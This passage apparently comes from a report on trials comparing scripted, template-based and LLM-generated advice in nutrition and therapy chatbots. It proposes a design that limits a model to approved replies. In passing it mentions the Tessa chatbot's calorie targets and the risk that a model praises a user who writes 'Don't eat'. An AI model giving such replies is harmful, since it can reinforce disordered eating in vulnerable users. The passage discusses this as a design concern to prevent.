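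*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a nutrition trial that better isolates the effect of wording. For seven weeks in 2024, 26 people received templated comments on their food diaries, 27 received comments that an LLM had rephrased, and 28 received rephrased comments plus nutritional counselling from the chatbot. The first two groups differed mainly in whether the wording came from a template or an LLM. But with groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the food diaries.

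No published trial from 2026 seems to compare scripted with generated advice. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied 185 adults and compared a generative therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only completed assessments, but it had no scripted group.

None of these trials tests the most promising compromise, in which a language model interprets the user's message but can answer only with an approved reply. Woebot's 98% suggests that a model could fix many of the misunderstandings that frustrated Tessa's users, and limiting it to approved replies would still prevent it from giving calorie targets. The model could still choose praise in reply to "Don't eat", so the writers would also need to add a better reply to the list. A useful trial would compare this design with a keyword-driven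 script and with freely generated replies, and would need about 390 people in each group to detect an effect as small as Tessa's.
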